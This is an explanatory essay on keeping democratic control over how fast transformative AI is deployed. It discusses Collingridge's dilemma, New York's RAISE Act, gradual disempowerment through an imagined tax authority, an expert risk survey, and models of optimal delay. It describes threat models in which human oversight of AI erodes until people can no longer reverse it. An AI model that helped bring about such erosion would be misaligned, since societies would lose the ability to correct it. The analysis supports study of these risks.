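# Preserving a society's ability to decide how fast transformative AI is deployed

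## What a society needs in order to decide how fast AI arrives

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence able to change the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei makes the same comparison and names nuclear weapons as another technology on this scale. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies building the most capable systems, and he thinks AI of roughly this power is likely if present trends hold for another year or two. Whether a system is transformative depends on its effects, so one that takes over half the office work in a country qualifies even if it does worse on exams than a system that changes nothing outside the laboratory.

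A society that wants a say in how fast transformative AI is deployed needs institutions that can learn what is happening, debate it, and act while they can still affect the outcome. People who disagree about whether AI is good or bad may well share an interest in having such institutions.

### Development, deployment and diffusion

The arrival of AI consists of three processes that run at different speeds. Development is building a more capable system, deployment is releasing it for use, and diffusion is its spread through workplaces and institutions.

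Development depends on computing power, money and research, and lately on AI as well. Amodei writes that in four years models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. Governments can slow development by limiting the computing power used for training. Pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without necessarily stopping them, mostly applies at this stage, and several proposals for it appeared in 2026.

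Deployment can take an afternoon once a system exists, so the natural way to slow it is to require a check before release. Amodei wants outside testers to examine the largest models for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. He also wants the government to be able to block a release, similar to how the US Federal Aviation Administration oversees aircraft. But a check at release would miss some risks, because a company can use an unreleased model for its own research, and that model may speed up development or do damage before anyone deploys it.

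Diffusion is usually the slowest stage. By Amodei's figures, a drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the American or European regulatory pipeline, so a molecule that an AI designs this year might reach patients around 2034. Hospitals, courts and firms also have to buy a system, retrain people and rewrite their procedures. Licensing, purchasing rules, liability and labour law all slow diffusion. Inertia slows it too, but nobody chose that delay and a society can't rely on it.

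A law that slows one of the three processes can leave the other two unaffected. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion). It doesn't cover a bank or hospital that only uses such a model, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so it does almost nothing to slow diffusion. A ban on training larger models would have the same limit, because existing systems would continue to spread for years.

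### Five requirements

Deliberative capacity is a society's ability to learn about a choice, argue over it, decide, and have the decision take effect. It depends on time, information, authority, leverage and reversibility, and a society that lacks any one of these can lose that ability.

The most obvious need is time. Suppose a parliament opens an inquiry into AI tutors in schools and reports after two years. If the schools have changed products twice by then, the report will describe software they no longer use. Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello while an army cuts down his forest. He grants that governments often have good reason to be slow, because their powers are serious, so simply telling legislatures to hurry is a poor answer.

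Information can exist without reaching the people who need it. Under the RAISE Act, a developer must report a serious safety incident to a new state office within 72 hours, but the governor and legislative leaders won't get their first annual summary of those incidents until 2028, with the details aggregated and the names removed, according to DWT. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a stronger version of the law, already under discussion, that would require independent audits and could limit the computing resources AI companies use. If it comes to a vote in 2027, legislators won't yet have the first summary. The information is even further from reaching voters, which is part of the case for citizens' assemblies, in which residents picked by lot hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations.

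A society also needs someone with the authority to decide. According to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), President Trump signed an order aimed at overriding state AI laws a week before Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act. The order directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". If a challenge to the RAISE Act succeeds, New Yorkers will have debated and legislated on a matter they had no authority to decide. Little deliberation would be lost if Congress took up the question instead, but Axios described Congress as struggling to agree on any federal standard.

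Leverage is what a group can withhold, such as work, votes or taxes, to make others take its interests into account. Without it, a group may see its decisions overturned by those who dislike them. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul responded with amendments that the politics magazine City & State (2025) called a complete rewrite. Caitlin Andrews, reporting for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, attributed the weaker final text to pressure from the technology industry. The changes can also be read as an elected official's own judgment, since Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties without enough detail. Legislative leaders recovered some of what they had lost, so they had some leverage, but not enough to keep the bill they had passed.

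The size of the penalties also matters. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) sets out a rule that no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. A developer counts as large from $500 million in yearly revenue, so a full year of refusal would cost the smallest such company less than 0.1% of its revenue. Other fines in the act run to $3 million, but even that would hardly deter a company of that size. Workers have a different kind of leverage because employers need them, but it shrinks as AI does more of the work. This is one route to gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI replaces them in many small steps.

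Reversibility is the ability to undo a decision that turns out badly. A city might hand its benefit claims to an AI system, let its caseworkers go, and find three years later that the system refuses too many valid claims. The council could vote to go back, but by then the caseworkers would have other jobs, the files would be in the vendor's format, and training replacements would take longer than the council's term. Even a lawful and popular vote would change nothing. This is called lock-in, a situation that nobody can any longer reverse without unacceptable expense or disruption.

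### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge made the classic argument that these five requirements tend not to hold at the same time. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but do not know its social consequences, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*). His example was the car. In 1908 its makers could easily have altered its design and use, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution. By the time the pollution was plain, cities, jobs and habits had grown up around the car.

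The problem is hard to solve because the process that reveals a technology's effects also makes the technology hard to control. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that these effects become visible only as people deploy the technology, scale it up and build it into social and economic life. As they do so, they also come to depend on it. Collingridge's case studies trace the inflexibility of mature technologies to entrenched positions, competition, long lead times and scale. Competition is a particular difficulty for AI, because a firm that gives up a useful system alone gives its rivals an advantage.

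*Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* argues that this is not really a dilemma. The strict version requires every moment to be either too early or too late, and nothing guarantees that. There may be a middle period in which people know enough to decide and can still realistically change course. The practical worry about AI is that this period gets shorter.

Suppose the harms of a technology become clear ten years after its launch, and reversing it becomes unaffordable after twenty. Society then has ten years in which it knows about the harms and can still reverse the technology. If it needs four years to debate and legislate, it has six to spare. Now suppose everything about the technology happens five times faster, but the harms are no worse. They become clear after two years and reversal becomes unaffordable after four, which leaves two years for a decision that still takes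 four. In general, if the period for a decision originally lasts *w* years, the technology speeds up *s* times and a decision takes *d* years, the decision comes in time only if *w*/*s* is at least *d*. In this example, the society can cope with a speed-up of at most two and a half times.

Even this is slightly optimistic, because it assumes that learning speeds up along with everything else. Some effects take years to observe. Nobody can find out in six months how a childhood with AI tutors affects people at twenty-five, or whether laid-off accountants eventually find comparable work. If the harms in the example take five years to show and reversal becomes impractical after four, there is no middle period in which society can see the harms and still reverse course.

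All three quantities can also move in the other direction. Slow diffusion postpones the point of no return. Better testing, some of it done with AI's help, produces knowledge sooner, and a legislature that has drafted its rules in advance needs less time to pass them. Collingridge emphasized postponing the point of no return, and advised making decisions that are reversible, correctable and flexible, so that a society acting in ignorance can recover from its mistakes.

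Amodei cites the dilemma by name to explain why Anthropic asked only for transparency laws in 2025. Rules written before the risks were clear might have missed them, so the company backed measures that, in his phrase, "preserve optionality", and promised better information later. By June 2026 he considered that phase over and called for binding rules, though he worried that governments' new willingness to act was at least a year behind the technology. His main evidence came from building a model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which exposed serious cybersecurity risks.

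### A test and a law in 2026

One year's dates show how far apart the speeds can be. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that measures how well AI learns unfamiliar tasks. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the aim by trial and error. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people could solve all of the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

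Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, six months after the legislature passed it and about three months before ARC Prize announced its ARC-AGI-3 test on 25 March 2026. She signed the final, amended text two days after that announcement, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* put the better of those two leading models at 0.43% around the beginning of May. In early September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*), and on 17 November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% (ARC Prize, *Results*). That same day, more than six weeks before the act was due to take effect, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce it (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

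The law takes effect 378 days after being signed. A perfect score on the test came 237 days after its launch, and most of the improvement in scores happened within about four months.

The two highest scores come from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, which preserves a model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long sessions. On the standard setup, where a model carries forward only the notes it selects, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the second figure, from ARC Prize, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Since ARC Prize began reporting both setups only in September, the rise from under 1% to 70.3% is probably the fairer comparison. That rise is still enormous, and it surprised the people who built the test, who had guessed that AI would continue to need more moves than people do.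 On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels.

A benchmark score can also change more easily than a society can. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, ARC Prize does not claim that the model that mastered them has general intelligence, and no office or hospital changed because of the score. Part of the law's delay was deliberate, since companies need notice and the state had to set up an office, and New York was quick by legislative standards. But lawmakers settled the text when the best systems could do almost nothing on this test, and the law will first bind companies whose systems can do most or all of it. If this ability had been dangerous, the whole change would have happened after the law was signed and before it could be enforced.

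### What would count as success

A society has kept its deliberative capacity if it can still choose to deploy AI faster, slower or differently, and that choice would take effect. Slow deployment alone doesn't show that a society has this capacity, because the cause may be a power grid with no room for more demand rather than a decision. A country that hears the evidence and votes to go ahead at full speed has kept the capacity if it could still call a halt the following year.

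"Different" matters as much as the other two, because people may want different speeds for different uses of AI. Amodei wants regulators to approve AI-designed medicines sooner and wants policy to slow job losses. These goals are compatible, but they require controls that can treat a laboratory and a payroll department differently, which a single limit on model size cannot do.

Keeping the choice open has drawbacks. The city in the earlier example would have had to keep paying some caseworkers it did not strictly need, and a pause for testing delays whatever good the system would have done. It is also hard to tell whether a society still has the ability to choose, since an ability that nobody uses leaves no record. The best evidence comes from whether governments succeed when they try to change the pace.

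## How a society can lose the ability to decide without choosing to

A government may not discover that it has lost the ability to slow AI down until it tries. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues, is the best-known account of how this could happen. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control through many small decisions to replace them with AI, each made for a sensible reason. Earlier writers on AI catastrophe mostly imagined machines that seize control quickly.

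### Why institutions serve people, and why they might stop

Institutions serve people partly because elections and courts push them to, and partly because they need people. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, a company needs workers and customers, and a culture needs people to make things and pass them on. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) summarize this idea in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, writing that power is spread as widely as it is because no economy, government or culture can yet run without people's work, thinking and agreement. A ruler who mistreats everybody ends up with officials who work slowly and taxpayers who hide their income.

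AI makes institutions less dependent on people by doing their work. If software can audit accounts, patrol a border and write the evening news, the people who used to do these jobs can still vote, but they can no longer influence decisions by refusing to work.

Firms and countries that hold back on AI are at a competitive disadvantage. A country that keeps slow human procedures, for example, may lose investment or fall behind militarily. Losing control in one area also makes it harder to regain control in the others, because company money pays for lobbying, laws determine which companies make money, and culture shapes what voters think to ask for. By the time the public tries to use politics to fix the economy, economic changes may already have altered the political system.

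A society can lose the ability to decide even if its AI systems obey instructions. A system can do exactly what a ministry tells it to while the ministry's officials have less and less reason to care what citizens want.

Oil states offer a rough test of whether governments are more accountable to people they need, because a government funded by oil depends less on its taxpayers. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), found that countries with more oil wealth tend to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed individual countries over long periods and found no sign that oil made them more authoritarian. The link is therefore plausible but disputed. Oil states also still need people for almost everything except revenue, while a heavily automated state might not.

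### One tax authority, from letters to rules

Suppose a national tax authority starts by letting AI answer its letters. Taxpayers get a reply in a minute instead of six weeks, and nobody misses the old system. Next, the AI checks returns and drafts assessments for officials to approve. An official who used to decide 40 cases in an eight-hour day, with twelve minutes for each, now gets 400 drafts a day and has 72 seconds for each. She approves them because they are nearly always right. When she retires, the authority doesn't replace her.

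Then companies start using AI to search the tax code for gaps and find new ones every week, while officials need a year to close one. Neighbouring countries offer investors binding tax rulings overnight. The tax authority asks parliament to let its AI system amend the technical rules, and parliament agrees because the country is losing revenue. As a safeguard, a committee can veto any amendment within 30 days, but it receives 900 amendments a month.

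Meanwhile, as AI does more of the paid work, the government collects less tax from wages and more from the few companies that own AI systems and data centres. The finance ministry would rather annoy voters than lose its largest taxpayers, so it listens to those companies when it sets the system's goals. People also ask AI assistants whether their tax assessments are fair, and journalists use similar assistants to explain the rules, so fewer people form an opinion about tax without AI.

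Eventually a party wins an election on a promise to simplify the tax code and put officials back in charge. It has the votes to do both, but nobody at the ministry has written a tax rule for ten years, the rules refer to data that only the AI system can process, and switching back would cost months of revenue. So the minister leaves the system running and asks it to draft a simpler code.

Nobody in this story voted to give up control of taxation. Most of what happened was ordinary delegation, which isn't disempowerment by itself. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, reserve the term "permanent disempowerment" for cases where people have lost both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way to restore it. People who delegate may keep effective decision rights, the option to replace the system, and institutions able to revise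 the arrangement. One tax authority can't disempower a civilisation, but the same test works on a small scale. When the official had 72 seconds per case, the country could easily have reversed the delegation. By the election, it no longer had the practical means to decide, although it still had the legal right.

Delegating rule-making is probably the least certain step. A manager with a budget can automate letters, but letting software amend tax rules takes an act of parliament, and many constitutions reserve taxation to the legislature. This legal barrier would be much weaker if ministers habitually signed whatever the system drafted, since that requires no change in the law.

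### Short-sighted policy

Competition affects a tax authority only indirectly, because no rival can take its customers. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) proposes a mechanism that would work even without rivals. Governments tend to deal with visible crises and neglect slow, invisible risks. Sahoo calls this habit policy myopia and argues that it is the main route to disempowerment once very capable AI helps allocate public resources.

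AI systems that select what gets attention make short, emotional crises look more urgent than structural problems. Each crisis then takes money and experts away from prevention, until the institution can no longer do long-range work even if asked. Finally, the AI systems continue to act on the values people wrote into them years earlier, because nobody still has the expertise or standing to challenge them.

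In the tax authority, this might begin with a scandal over late refunds. The ministry moves the six people who understand the rule-making system to the refund desk, where they are obviously useful. After the third such scandal, they have found other jobs and nobody who understands the system is left, although no budget included a decision to give up that knowledge.

Sahoo simulated the mechanism with a set of equations. In the simulation, human capacity fell below the point of no return within 15 to 20 years. With two common safeguards, procedures for contesting decisions and guaranteed attention for high-impact problems, it reached that point in 25 to 35 years. These figures come from a model rather than observations of real institutions, so they can't support a forecast.

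Sahoo's reasoning about safeguards is more useful than the dates. A right to contest an AI decision requires auditors, lawyers and officials who understand the decision, and the process removes those people. But Sahoo probably goes too far in calling the outcome a rational equilibrium that ordinary safeguards can only delay. Governments sometimes protect long-range institutions from immediate crises, as they have with independent central banks and national audit offices. In proposing constitutionally protected budgets for prevention, Sahoo himself assumes that they can do so again.

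### Signs an observer could watch

Four quantities would show whether a country was moving in this direction. Governments publish good figures for only part of one of them.

| Sign | Worrying trend | What exists today |
|---|---|---|
| Share of state revenue that comes from wages | It falls while total revenue holds up | The OECD publishes income tax and social contributions every year, but its income tax figures mix wages with other income |
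| Share of consequential decisions that staff can explain and reverse | It falls, or no one in the agency knows it | No official series; appeal statistics cover only the people who appeal |
| Cost of running a service without AI | It rises beyond what a legislature could fund | No official series; some agencies rehearse short outages |
| Time from public objection to actual change | It grows, or stays the same while the technology speeds up | No official series, although public records hold many of the dates |

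Income tax and social contributions bring in roughly half of all tax revenue in the average OECD country, so a large fall in wages would show up clearly in tax receipts. But receipts from these sources could also fall because a government chose to tax wages less and capital more, which workers might welcome. The fall would be worrying if society were also becoming less able to explain and reverse decisions.

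An agency could measure its ability to decide without AI fairly cheaply. It could draw 200 recent consequential decisions at random and count how many its staff could explain correctly and reverse within a month with the AI switched off. If they managed 140, the estimate for all such decisions would be 70%, give or take about six percentage points. Repeating the test every year would reveal a decline long before an election did. The hard part is choosing which decisions count as consequential, because an agency that wanted a good score could fill the sample with easy ones.

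A vote to stop using AI is meaningful only if the society can still afford to do without it. If a service costs €1 billion a year with AI and €1.5 billion without it, a parliament can decide that the difference is worth paying. If the service would cost €10 billion without AI, it practically can't, and no amount of money will help if the trained staff no longer exist. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act doesn't cover tax offices, but it is a start, because it requires banks to have exit plans for technology suppliers that support their critical functions.

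The Dutch childcare benefits scandal gives a discouraging baseline for how long it takes to correct a mistake. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the tax authority for how it had stopped benefits to more than two hundred families. By the time the cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021, there were tens of thousands of known victims. The authority had used software to flag risky claims, but people still ran the system and wrote its rules. If an institution full of officials needs over three years to correct itself, more automation isn't the only concern, and an observer should compare each country with its own past rather than with an ideal.

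### What 272 experts expected

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 specialists from 37 countries to rate 24 kinds of AI risk, including this one, between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may revise their own. There were three rounds, and 214 participants completed them all. For each risk they knew about, participants spread 100 points across five levels of harm it might cause in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an authoritarian lock-in of the world.

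One of the 24 was loss of human agency and autonomy. The definition covers both people delegating key decisions to AI and AI making decisions that reduce human control. This could leave people disempowered, unable to shape their lives, or "cognitively enfeebled". Nearly half the panel, 127 people, named it as an area of expertise.

The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took no new measures. With cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, which the study called pragmatic mitigations, all 24 remained at 5% or more and five stayed above 10%. Loss of agency was not one of those five, so the panel's average for it with mitigations lies between roughly 5% and 10%. It was also not among the five most severe risks without new measures.

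The panel was more worried about several drivers of the process Kulveit and colleagues describe. It estimated an 18% chance that centralisation of power would lead to catastrophe without new measures (confidence interval about 12% to 25%), and an 11% chance with them. For competitive dynamics, the estimate was 17% without new measures and 7% with them. For inequality and unemployment, it was still 11% with new measures. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study for general readers, suggests that such structural problems may need competition policy and labour protections as well as guardrails on AI models.

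The method probably understates gradual disempowerment relative to sudden disasters. A process that takes twenty years scores low on a five-year horizon, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds are easier to picture for attacks than for slow social change. One participant said that loss of agency will be neglected over the next five years, although "all the leverage" for avoiding the worst outcomes might lie in those years.

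Other features of the study probably push its percentages up. Many participants volunteered, participants rated only risks they had worked on, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than trained forecasters do. Earlier forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, though they used a far higher threshold for catastrophe, 800 million deaths in one case. The study is decent evidence that many specialists take loss of agency seriously, but its percentages are much weaker evidence of how likely that loss is.

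An older survey by Elon University addressed control more directly. 56% of experts expected that by 2035 designers would not be building systems that let people easily control most technology-aided decisions. The other 44% said they "hope or expect" the opposite, so the share who actually expected it may have been smaller.

### Would people put up with it?

In the tax example the public barely reacts until the end. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, considers this unrealistic. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out the social mechanisms that could slow or reverse it. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811–12, and to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded protection from AI. The workers AI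 displaces now are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising. Layoffs may provoke resistance whether or not AI caused them, as long as the public blames AI.

Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it, because countries have different institutions, which could lead to very different outcomes. The European Union has stronger worker protections and social insurance than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over how companies deploy AI. He even expects that fear of advanced AI may set off a political upheaval before the technology arrives and change its course. He calls this a "social singularity".

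This is a good criticism of any version of the argument that treats the loss as inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues do respond to the possibility of revolt, arguing that a state with AI-enhanced security forces could contain one. Jedlička thinks they give revolt too little attention, and he is probably right, since armies and police forces still consist largely of people, some of whom would side with the crowd.

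Most peaceful resistance works by withholding something others need. The screenwriters' strike could work because studios needed scripts, but a strike by people whose work AI already does for less would hurt only the strikers. The Luddites lost, and Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. He also expects a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on AI, to defend it. Differences between countries protect a cautious country only if it can withstand competition from a less cautious one.

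Jedlička concedes that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest breaks out, and that a suppressed uprising could entrench the existing order for decades. Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing. A backlash can change the outcome if it comes while employers and governments still need people, but it might achieve very little ten years later.

### Could people lose power and still be better off?

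Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, replied to Kulveit and colleagues that growing AI power need not make people worse off, because trade is not zero-sum. If the economy grows tenfold and people's share falls from 100% to 20%, they have twice as much as before. Most people today have very little power over the world economy yet live far better than medieval kings did, so relative power is a poor guide to welfare.

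The arithmetic is right, and it shows that a shrinking share doesn't by itself imply poverty. But gains from trade don't guarantee a decent income. Suppose an hour of machine time produces ten audits or a hundred letters, and an hour of a person's time produces one audit or two letters. Total output is highest if the person does audits and the machine writes the letters, so the person and the machine's owner both have a reason to trade. But if machine time costs $5 an hour, a machine audit costs 50 cents, and no employer will pay the person more than that for an hour's work. Wages stay high only if machine time is scarce and expensive, or if some work still requires a person.

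Barnett's case is therefore stronger for people as owners than as workers. Someone with shares, land or a claim on public revenue can prosper without a wage. But those claims depend on laws, and on a state that keeps enforcing them for people it no longer needs. A defender of Barnett could reply that the companies and AI systems doing the trading would also have an interest in secure property rights, and that confiscating one group's property would frighten everyone else. That is a real restraint, but many governments have taken land from the weak while protecting the property of the powerful.

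Even if Barnett is right about welfare, a society could become rich and still lose the ability to choose. Sienicki and Sienicki's definition allows for permanent disempowerment amid material prosperity. In the tax example, every citizen might receive a generous yearly payment from the new revenue, even though the government could no longer rewrite the tax code. Some people would accept that bargain, and it isn't obviously foolish. If they voted for it knowing the terms, the society would have made a choice, unlike the country in the example. But they would also be choosing for their children, who could not reverse the decision if the payments stopped.

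## Deciding how long to wait and what the time is for

A society that can still choose the pace of AI has to decide whether to delay a system and for how long. While people wait, they can find out how dangerous the system is and make it safer, but they go without whatever good it would have done. In models of this tradeoff, the best delay ranges from none to several centuries, depending mainly on how fast people would learn during the wait and how much they would lose by waiting.

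### A formula for the best delay

Suppose a new AI system has a probability *p* of causing a disaster that would cost *L*. Safety work removes the same proportion of the remaining risk every year, so after *T* years the expected loss is *p*·*L*·exp(−*kT*), where a larger *k* means faster progress. Each year of waiting also costs *c* in lost benefits. The total cost of a delay is therefore

*p*·*L*·exp(−*kT*) + *cT*

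Waiting longer makes sense as long as the extra time reduces expected loss by more than it costs. The best delay is *T* = (1/*k*)·ln(*k*·*p*·*L*/*c*), when the gain from waiting a little longer equals the cost. If *k*·*p*·*L* is less than *c*, the best delay is zero.

Suppose the risk is 10%, the loss is 1, and each year of waiting loses 0.01, or 1% of what is at stake. With *k* = 0.5, the best delay is about 3.2 years. The first year of work lowers the expected loss by 3.9 percentage points, while the delay adds one. By the fourth year, another year of work would lower it by less than the delay adds. The risk has then fallen to 2%, and the total expected loss, including the loss from waiting, is about 5.2%, compared with 10% from going ahead immediately.

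With *k* = 0.05, the first year of waiting would reduce the risk by only half a percentage point, so the best delay is zero even though the risk is still 10%. Slow safety progress is therefore a reason not to wait. Very fast progress also shortens the best delay, because the work is soon finished. In this example, the best delay is longest, at 3.7 years, when *k* is about 0.27.

The best delay depends heavily on *c*. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out that 170,000 people die every day, or about 0.75% of the world's population each year. If *L* is the death of everybody and advanced AI would quickly prevent all ordinary deaths, *c* would be close to 0.01. If it would prevent only a tenth of them, *c* would be nearer 0.001. The best delay would then be almost eight years with fast safety progress. With slow progress, it would be 32 years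 instead of zero.

### Why faster growth can call for slower adoption

The formula treats deployment as a single event. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman 2024) instead models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses, an outcome the paper calls a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors using it can't switch back, and the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become. One of the paper's examples is secondary schools, which might be unable to give up language models even after learning that the models harm students.

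Each year without a disaster is some evidence that none will come. In the paper's worked example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that one is still to come falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. A sector should switch to the new technology once the extra output is worth more than the expected irreversible damage, so the sectors with the least potential for harm should switch first.

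In the example, the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, starting from the same level. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the new technology can't switch back. According to the formula behind the example, the first sectors switch after about 18 years, half by year 35, and the last around year 43. Adoption accelerates because expected damage is proportional to the chance of disaster, so when that chance halves, society can accept roughly twice as much potential damage in the next sector.

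If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster improvement delays adoption because the potential damage grows along with the technology's capabilities. With a discount rate of 4%, a loss that starts at $1 a year and grows by 2.6% annually is worth about $71 today, while one that grows by 3.8% is worth $500. Fast growth also puts most of the technology's value far in the future, so a few years' delay loses only a small part of it. This result holds only if the damage after a disaster would exceed what the technology produces; if the damage would be smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

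The figures of 40 and 60 years are not good estimates for AI. The new technology in the example is no better than the old one at first, so early adopters gain almost nothing. If it were twice as productive from the start, about a quarter of sectors would switch immediately and the last one would switch after 23 years. If a disaster took two years on average to appear instead of twenty, the last sector in the original example would switch after about 12 years. The model also requires growth to stay below the discount rate, so it doesn't apply to the explosive growth that some people expect from AI.

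A more serious problem is the assumption that people learn about the danger equally fast whether or not they use the technology. Collingridge thought that many effects become visible only through use. If he was right, a society that waits without trying the technology will learn little. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge the problem and suggest studying experiments in which a few sectors adopt early.

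Their model gives a good reason not to leave the timing to firms. A firm that bears only part of the damage it causes will adopt too early, and the most harmful uses may come first if they are profitable, as disinformation might be for a social media platform. A tax that varies by sector could correct this in principle. A cruder rule could also help, by letting low-damage sectors adopt when they choose and making the others wait until the risk is lower.

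### Superintelligence as risky surgery

Bostrom considers when it would be best to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He compares humanity to a heart patient who will die without an operation but might die during it. Waiting may bring a better surgeon, but the disease gets worse in the meantime. His analysis counts only the interests of people alive today.

His simplest model offers a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. He supposes that with it, medicine could hold everybody's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching carries a risk *x* of killing everybody immediately, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*)·1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. But if superintelligence added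 only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33%, so the 97% figure depends almost entirely on the assumption about ageing. It also doesn't mean that people should accept such a risk, because they could wait for a lower one.

Bostrom next lets people choose a date while safety work reduces the risk. The table shows some of the optimal delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Each column after the second adds an assumption.

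| Initial risk and yearly reduction | Every year of life counts equally | Future years discounted by 3% a year | Life after launch is also twice as good | Extra years also have diminishing value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, falling by 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years |
| 20%, falling by 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.9 years | 2.3 years |
| 50%, falling by 1% | None | 29 years | None | 4.4 years |
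| 50%, falling by 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because it shrinks the value of the centuries that a successful launch would add, but barely reduces the weight given to the danger of dying soon. Diminishing returns also lengthen the wait. Ten extra years mean more to somebody who would otherwise live 30 than to somebody who would live 1,390, so people have less reason to gamble the years they already expect. But if life after the launch would be much better, people lose more with each year of waiting.

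These adjustments barely matter when safety work halves the risk every year. When it removes only 1% of the risk a year, the answer ranges from no delay to 29 years, depending on the adjustments. To use the model, a government would therefore need a good estimate of how fast safety work progresses, which nobody has.

Falling mortality is another reason to wait, since fewer people die during the delay. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, a system is ready now with a 50% risk, and safety work progresses very fast for a few months before slowing down. The best pause is 1.3 years. If ordinary medicine had already brought death rates down to the 1,400-year level, the best pause would be 6.3 years, or almost 15 with a discount rate of 1.5%. Existing AI might help lower death rates that far. This could change Bostrom's results a great deal, but he gives no probability for it.

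He expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the actual system to study. In many of his scenarios, the best course is therefore to develop superintelligence quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Somebody would have to hold back a finished and immensely valuable system when competitive pressure to release it would probably be highest. An unreleased system can also do damage inside the company that built it.

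In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström classed Bostrom's paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom replied that he would not endorse its perspective, all things considered, and that he had studied it as one part of a more complex view.

Even among people alive today, no single date is best for everybody. Bostrom notes that old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch than young and comfortable people, who can more easily wait. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* finds that risks of a few per cent from deploying artificial general intelligence could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger risks. A company founder and a schoolchild could agree on every fact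 and still want different dates, so the choice is political as well as technical.

A society also does not have to fix the launch date in advance. When Bostrom adds safety tests to his model, the best policy is to launch soon if a system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. He notes that the tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

### Safety research, adaptation and deliberation

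In all these models, waiting is worthwhile only if something improves in the meantime. If everyone involved simply waits out a three-year pause, *k* is zero and each year is a pure loss.

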